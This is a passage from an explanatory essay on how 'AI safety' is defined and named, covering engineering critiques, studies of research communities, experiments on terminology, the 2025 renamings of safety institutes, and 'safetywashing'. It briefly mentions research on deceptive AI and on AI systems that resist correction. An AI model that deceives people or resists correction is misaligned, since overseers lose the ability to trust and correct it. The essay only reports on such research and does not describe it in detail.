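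A separate name for work on preventing extinction, such as "existential safety", makes it possible to see how much of that work anyone is doing. If a government announces £100 million for AI safety, nobody can tell from the announcement whether any of it will go towards preventing extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) also objects to using "safety" for extinction alone, because this implies that bias in an AI system used by the police is not a matter of safety for the people it affects. "Existential safety" avoids that implication, because people can still use "safety" for other harms.

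Some people prefer to focus on extinction because the idea attracts attention and money. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues that this focus is harmful when it crowds out other research or makes the public distrust AI governance. It also rejects the objection that present-day fixes won't scale to superintelligence, pointing out that aviation safety developed through decades of learning from failures. The comparison only partly supports a wide field, because learning from failure would be impossible after extinction.

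### Safety as engineers use the word

Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on systems such as nuclear plants and weapons, thinks AI researchers misuse the word "safety", mainly by confusing it with alignment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety in engineering as preventing a system from affecting its environment in an undesirable or harmful way. To an engineer, a statement of what people want a system to do is a requirement, and an aligned system is one that meets its requirements. Safety concerns the harm a system might do whether or not it meets them.

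Suppose a farmer wants a drone to spray every part of a field with pesticide. A drone that does this perfectly may also spray someone walking on a footpath. Safety engineers would treat this as a hazard, estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, and add a rule that the drone must stop spraying when anyone is within 50 metres. Khlaaf thinks AI developers have been able to avoid this kind of work by treating a system as safe if it does what it was intended to do.

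Khlaaf's criticism applies best to a developer who calls a model safe because it does what its users want. It applies less well to MIRI, which uses "alignment" for whatever helps produce good outcomes. Bostrom's paperclip machine does its damage while carrying out its instructions, so some of the field's founders had nearly the same worry as she did.

She also thinks nobody can properly assess the risks of a general-purpose model unless its developers say what it is for. The makers of a self-driving car specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car should work, such as motorways in daylight. A chatbot might draft poems or advise on drug doses, and so many possible uses create too many risks to assess. An engineer told that a chatbot is "safe" would want to know which uses that covers.

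In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI developers and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism". They say these groups have weakened the meanings of established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", so that unverifiable claims sound like engineering. Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military AI, where they expect lower standards to put soldiers and civilians at risk.

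They also object to AI developers deciding how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

Soares's standard for a "safe" AGI is far looser. It allows up to a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. At that limit, an average person would have at least a 6 per cent chance of dying, about 600 times the risk Starr would have allowed from nuclear power in a year. Soares thought developers who met this standard could reduce the risk much further, but Khlaaf and West would not let AI researchers choose the limit.

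Engineers use "safety" more narrowly than either side of the debate about AI may like. Fearnley and Habli (2025) write in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that safety science traditionally deals with harm to human health, property and the environment. They think the word has undergone "concept creep", a term from psychology for the gradual broadening of words about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones, and now includes shunning a colleague. In AI, "safety" has expanded to include systemic injustice, existential risk and milder effects on mental wellbeing.

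According to Fearnley and Habli, a broad meaning of "safety" encourages developers to consider more kinds of harm and obliges them to specify which ones a safety case covers, but it also causes conflict. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". They don't argue that a broad meaning is good or bad overall.

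Death is the most obvious harm that safety engineers try to prevent, but Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as an addition because it also includes the loss of people's ability to shape their own future. Still, if they are right about the tradition, both the people who put bias at the centre of AI safety and those who put loss of control there have moved away from it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work doesn't have to use the methods of safety engineering to belong to the field, though they don't reply to Khlaaf directly. Requiring those methods would exclude theorists who study whether intelligent agents in general have reasons to seek power or deceive people, because hazard analysis isn't a good way to answer that question. It would also exclude proposals to license models above a certain size.

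This is a good objection to a definition based on method, but it doesn't answer Khlaaf's complaint. Her definition of safety, like theirs, is about harm, but she adds a view of the work somebody must do before claiming that a particular system is safe. She could accept the theorist's paper as research on safety and still deny that it makes any system safe. The field of "AI safety" can therefore be defined broadly even if a product must pass a strict engineering test to be called "safe AI".

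The table applies each definition to the four projects. The engineering column uses both the traditional harms and the traditional methods.

| Project | Any harm from AI | Existential safety | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of hiring software | Yes | No, but may help indirectly | Not traditionally |
| Pedestrian recognition for cars | Yes | No, but may help indirectly | Yes |
| Biological weapon test | Yes | Yes, if the weapon could cause extinction | Yes, as part of a risk assessment |
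| Theory of deceptive AI | Yes | Yes | No |

### Whether the field is divided

In March 2023 an open letter called for AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, but some researchers who work on the harms AI already causes criticized it for giving too much attention to speculative ones. Bristow and colleagues describe how exchanges like this produced a picture of two hostile camps, one for ethics and one for safety or alignment, which they think is a caricature. People also disagree about whether recent progress is a real leap, whether AI companies have too much power and whether publishing powerful models is dangerous, and their answers don't sort them neatly into two groups.

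In a 2024 study of the AI safety community's culture, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues concluded that its practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite this as evidence that many people use the narrow definition. But such a study can't settle who should count as a member of the community, because researchers have to decide who belongs to it before they can study it.

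Published papers give a different impression. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and sorted them into eight groups by type of risk. These were selected from 2,783 papers, found by searching two large databases in November 2023 for papers on AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and by following references from 11 influential papers. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as blurred images or wrongly labelled data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included papers on AI systems that resist correction and the few papers that discussed extinction directly.

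Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues the work of ordinary safety engineering. This result depends heavily on what they searched for and where. A search for "robust" will naturally find papers about noise. They also left out, as they acknowledge, most papers that had not been peer-reviewed and all discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work on extinction appears. Their review is good evidence that a large peer-reviewed literature exists on the safety of ordinary systems, but not of how much attention the whole field gives to extinction.

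Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined which researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed these to 6,442 relevant papers using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, followed by a check with a language model. They labelled a paper "safety" or "ethics" if it matched keywords from only one list, and "mixed" if it matched both. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

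They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations among authors with at least two papers were within one group. If people in two groups of similar size chose partners without regard to group, the figure would be about 50 per cent. They also counted steps between authors, where one step links two people who have written a paper together. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random.

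So the two groups are somewhat separate, but the 83.1 per cent figure probably exaggerates this. Authors are labelled by their papers, so two people who always write together get the same label. Also, 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers were "mixed". Roytburg and Miller give separate in-group figures of 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. These combine to give exactly 83.1 per cent if there are only two groups, so they apparently left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

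They also warn that the two communities depend on a few well-connected people to link them. The top 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so this concentration is mostly a feature of the whole network rather than of the divide.

For the same set of papers, the size of the field depends greatly on the definition. The "safety" label applies to 2,874 papers, or 2.8 per cent of everything the conferences published. Adding the 609 mixed papers gives 3,483. Under the Safety Conception, the 2,959 ethics papers could also count, bringing the total to as many as 6,442, or 6.3 per cent. The actual figure would be somewhat lower, because some ethics papers are about justice or legitimacy and don't aim to reduce harm. Critch's definition would presumably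 give far fewer than 2,874, since many papers on the safety of present systems have nothing to do with extinction.

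## Do names change audiences and research?

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2014 about how people would react to "safe AI", but neither had tested anyone's reactions. People who argue about the field's name often assume that it also influences what researchers study. That effect is much harder to test than reactions are. An experimenter can give two random groups of people the same text with different names in it, but can't rerun a whole field of research under a different name.

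### "Algorithm", "computer program" or "AI"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on terms for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. In one, 397 adults, mostly British, each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence". With no other information about the system, they rated it on several scales from 1 to 5.

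The choice of term explained 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 36 per cent in how easily people could picture it. It explained less of the variation in how capable (18 per cent), controllable (14 per cent), human-like (14 per cent) and complex (11 per cent) the system seemed. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 for capability, while "sophisticated statistical model" scored 3.44.

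Some of this is unsurprising because the terms aren't synonyms. People can picture a computer because they have used one, and a computer is a different thing from a statistical model.

The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. On this question, none of the other nine terms differed significantly from "artificial intelligence". The largest gap was 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while the highest- and lowest-rated tasks were about 1.8 points apart. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing the system with a human may have led people to think of it simply as "not a human", whatever its name.

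In the other experiment, 622 adults read a short description of an employee called Chris. Some read that he had to check a particular machine part in a factory. Others read that his performance in a call centre was evaluated from recordings of his calls. Either "a manager" or a system with one of six names made the decision. The table shows average trust in the decision, from 1 to 7.

| Decision-maker | Evaluating Chris's work | Assigning him work |
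|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

People trusted a "statistical model" to evaluate Chris 1.19 points more than they trusted "artificial intelligence", a large effect of almost one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread). But for assigning him work, they trusted the "statistical model" least of all the names. It scored 0.34 points below "artificial intelligence", which could easily be chance, but it clearly no longer had an advantage. So a name that increases trust in one setting may not help in another.

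The task also affected trust more than the name did. People trusted "artificial intelligence" 2.46 points more to assign work than to evaluate it, about twice the largest difference between any two names for the same task. The names made no significant difference to answers on a longer set of seven questions about whether the procedure was just.

Langer and colleagues partly repeated an earlier study by Lee, who had found no significant difference between trust in a manager and trust in an algorithm to assign work. They would have confirmed her result if they had used only "computer program" or "robot", but contradicted it if they had used only "artificial intelligence". They conclude that a researcher's choice of term can decide whether a finding replicates. But their result also differed from Lee's when they used her term, "algorithm", so something other than the name must have changed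 too.

### When people have more to go on

An older survey of 2,000 Americans, reported in GovAI's *Appendix C*, found that a technology's name can change what people think of without changing what they want done about it. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, asked whether the technology should be carefully managed, and randomly called it "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots". Average agreement differed by less than a tenth of a point between the names. If the names had no effect, differences at least this large would still turn up about 15 per cent of the time.

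In another part of the survey, GovAI asked which of ten applications used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". The term made a significant difference to the answers for nine of them, including Google Search and driverless cars, so people evidently associated the terms with different machines.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the wording of whole articles. Their 815 American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Most read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. Some of these participants read that recommendation systems are "smart engines" that make predictions, while others read that the systems are "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions.

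The human-like wording had little or no effect on whether people feared losing control of AI, thought safety testing worked or expected AI to replace human workers. Fixed opinions don't explain this result, because a separate group of 97 people changed their views substantially after reading articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons.

These results may be compatible with the large effect on trust that Langer and colleagues found. Langer and colleagues argue that people rely on the term when they know little else, and their participants saw only a term and at most a few sentences. If so, the name "AI safety" matters most in a headline or a job advertisement, and much less to someone who reads the article or takes the job. But the studies also differ in that Langer and colleagues asked about trust in one system, while Hou and colleagues asked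 about AI in general, on which people may already have had firmer opinions.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about several kinds of AI risk on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A name that reminds people of extinction, such as "existential safety", might therefore attract less public support than plain "AI safety". This is only a guess, because the study varied the risk and not the name.

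### Surveys that include "AI safety"

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, came closer to testing the field's own name. It showed about 1,200 British adults the names and descriptions of several causes and asked them to rate how much they liked each from 1 to 7. "AI safety" scored 6.00 and "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95. "Effective giving", which means using evidence to choose charities, scored 5.65. "Longtermism", the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, scored 4.75.

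One of the researchers explained that, given these gaps, about 78 per cent of people would be expected to rate AI safety above longtermism, but only about 51 per cent would rate it above global catastrophic risk reduction.

This suggests that the public does not dislike the word "safety". But each name came with its own description, so people may have liked the work and been indifferent to the name. Respondents also rated several causes in a row, which encouraged them to compare them. The survey did not include "AI alignment", "high-assurance AI" or any other rival name for the same work.

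Rethink Priorities used a better design to test some other names in a survey of about 2,100 Americans. One group saw only names, another only descriptions, and a third both. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had the same description, which people in the third group saw under one name or the other at random. Any difference between that group's ratings of the two, beyond chance, must come from the name. Researchers could test "AI safety" against "AI alignment" in the same way.

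The survey also showed that some names mean little to people unfamiliar with them. Most names got lower ratings on their own than with a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer. "Effective giving" was one of the exceptions, perhaps because people could tell what it meant.

The participants in all these studies were members of the public, while Muehlhauser mainly wanted to attract brilliant researchers. A mathematician choosing a career may react to "AI safety" quite differently from a British adult in a survey.

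The informal polls are much weaker evidence than any of this. Voters in the 2014 poll under *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”* were partly predicting how other people would react. A critic of the term "AI alignment" later ran a Twitter poll to support his case, but it did not compare names. He used it to show that his followers, who were mostly from his own circles, disagreed about moral theory.

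People may also be poor at such predictions. Before publishing its surveys, Rethink Priorities posted six questions about the results on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts. The bettors got four of the six wrong. For example, they gave "AI safety" only a 28 per cent chance of being more popular than "effective giving". Six questions are too few to prove much, but the bettors' errors are a reason to distrust confident claims about a name's effects, including most of those from 2014.

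### Three institutions that dropped "safety"

In 2025, three official bodies took the word "safety" out of their names. Their announcements let readers compare each body's stated plans before and after the change.

Britain made the first change on 14 February, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would have a new criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

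This sounds narrower than the institute's original goal in November 2023, which, according to eWeek, was to "explore all the risks". But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. They could both be right if the institute had never done much work on bias, in which case the government mainly dropped a promise rather than existing work.

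The government still recognised the danger that worried MIRI. In a ministerial statement ten days later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), it said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with these risks. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus.

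Some readers still took the new name too narrowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* said the institute would now be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats, although the government's list also included biological weapons and fraud. LessWrong readers had predicted this misunderstanding of "secure AI" in 2014. But the magazine covers computer security, so its writers might have emphasised cyber threats under any name.

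In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI. AI Now warned that such systems could themselves threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyber-attacks.

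The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and said they would no longer limit innovators.

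The centre would still test AI models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with adversaries' systems and look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. Abroad, it would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

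Seven months earlier, the American institute had helped launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had very different aims. In its *Mission Statement* (2024), institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission planned to work together on research, testing and guidance, and to share information and tools with countries at every level of development. They used the phrase "AI safety" more than a dozen times in about a page and a half.

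In December 2025 this network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* listed the same ten members and named Britain as coordinator. It used the word "safety" only in the network's old name, and instead discussed measurement, evaluation and the trust people need before they will adopt AI.

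According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network had refocused on the science behind evaluation. It later produced a list of good practices and open questions for automated testing, which NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. That work would have fitted the old name as well as the new one, since common testing practices were already among the network's aims in 2024.

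| Body | Dropped, or no longer mentioned | Kept | New or more prominent |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Bias, freedom of speech | Testing models, risks from the models themselves | Criminal misuse, closer work with defence and police bodies |
| American institute | Safety as a stated aim | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Foreign AI systems, opposing foreign regulation |
| International network | Inclusion as a stated priority | Members, shared testing practices | Measurement science, trust and adoption |

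The table compares announcements, which are a poor record of what staff actually do. A government may leave a subject out of a one-page press release without stopping work on it, so a subject that is no longer mentioned has not necessarily been dropped. The clearest case of a subject leaving an agenda is bias, which the British government explicitly excluded.

### Did the names cause any of this?

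Observers disagreed about the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) called it a sign of a deeper shift in national priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. A statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

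Neither view implies that the name changed the work. The obvious explanation is that new political leaders wanted different priorities and changed both the agenda and the name to match. In that case, the two would have changed together even if the name had no influence.

The order of events in America supports this explanation. The term "AI safety" reportedly disappeared from US research agreements in March 2025, three months before the institute dropped "safety" from its name in June, so the new name can't have caused that change.

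Suppose two government institutes each spend 20 per cent of their budgets on bias. New ministers tell both to concentrate on national security, but rename only one of them. If spending on bias falls to 5 per cent at both, the new name made no difference. If it falls to 5 per cent at the renamed institute but only to 15 per cent at the other, the name may account for ten percentage points of the renamed institute's 15-point drop. But the ministers might have renamed the institute they most wanted to change, so the comparison would need several similar pairs.

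If an institute were renamed for an unrelated reason, such as a merger, while its instructions stayed the same, any later change in its work would be better evidence that names matter. None of the three bodies from 2025 meets both conditions. The network comes closest because its members stayed the same, but it renamed itself to reflect priorities that it said had already changed.

A name could also have slower effects that a comparison of announcements would miss. Someone who studies discrimination may not apply for a job at a "security" institute, even if the job is open to them. After a few years of such decisions, the staff would have different interests and might choose different projects. Researchers could look for this by comparing the backgrounds of applicants for the same post before and after a renaming, though a change of government may also put applicants off.

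In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks that Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing an "AI Dialogue". The different names may affect what people expect. An American who hears "super intelligence" may expect talks about losing control of AI, while a Chinese reader may expect talks about trade in chips. The names can't explain what the delegations discuss, because both will attend the same meetings.

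Researchers could test the name's effect by giving people in a third country the same news report, with one name or the other chosen at random, and asking what they think the talks will cover. Comparing American and Chinese opinion wouldn't test this, because the two publics differ in far more than the name they have heard.

### Old work under a new label

A name can also make a field appear to grow when researchers start using it for work they were already doing. Nanotechnology is a well-known example. In the 1980s Eric Drexler popularised the word for machines that would build things atom by atom. In 2000 the United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, which defined the field mainly by size, as work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Much ordinary chemistry and materials science already fitted that definition, so scientists could apply for the new funding without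 changing what they studied.

The same thing can happen with "AI safety". A conference might accept 200 papers on AI safety one year and 300 the next. If 80 of the extra 100 are on topics that the same authors used to call "robustness", research on AI safety has grown by 10 per cent, not 50. The relabelling isn't necessarily dishonest, since the authors may be right that their work prevents harm. But a government that looked only at the totals would greatly overestimate the amount of new research.

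A funder could test whether a name attracts different research or only different titles. It could send the same call for proposals to university departments, randomly calling the subject "AI safety" in some copies and "AI security" in others. It would then remove both terms from the proposals and have reviewers sort them by topic. If the two sets covered the same topics in the same proportions, the name would have changed only the wording.

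Companies can also present improvements in a model's general ability as improvements in its safety, which *Safetywashing* (2024) calls "safetywashing". The study compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests of safety) with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with capability and with the amount of computation used in training.

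In an invented example, five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a test of general knowledge, and 52, 58, 63, 71 and 76 on a safety test. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.997, where 1 would mean that they lie exactly on a straight line. The maker of the fifth model can truthfully announce the best safety score so far, but readers would learn almost nothing from this, because anyone who knew the model's general score could have predicted its safety score to within a point or two.

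*Safetywashing* therefore proposes defining AI safety more narrowly in machine-learning research, as a set of clear goals that researchers can empirically separate from general improvements in capability. Christiano's call for funding has a similar condition, that a project should advance alignment more than it advances AI in general. The narrower definition suits a funder who wants to pay for work that wouldn't happen otherwise.

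The definition conflicts with the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer, which counts research as AI safety if it aims to reduce harm. Suppose a medical chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers because its developers taught it more medicine. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could count that work as AI safety. Under the narrower definition, it would probably count as an ordinary improvement. Both definitions are reasonable, but a company that mixes them could take credit for safety research it never did.

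A high correlation also doesn't prove that safety improves by itself as models become more capable. The companies that can afford the most computation may also employ the most safety researchers. Their models would then score well on both kinds of test, even if extra capability did nothing for safety. To separate the effects of capability and safety work, researchers would need to compare models trained with the same amount of computation but different amounts of safety work.
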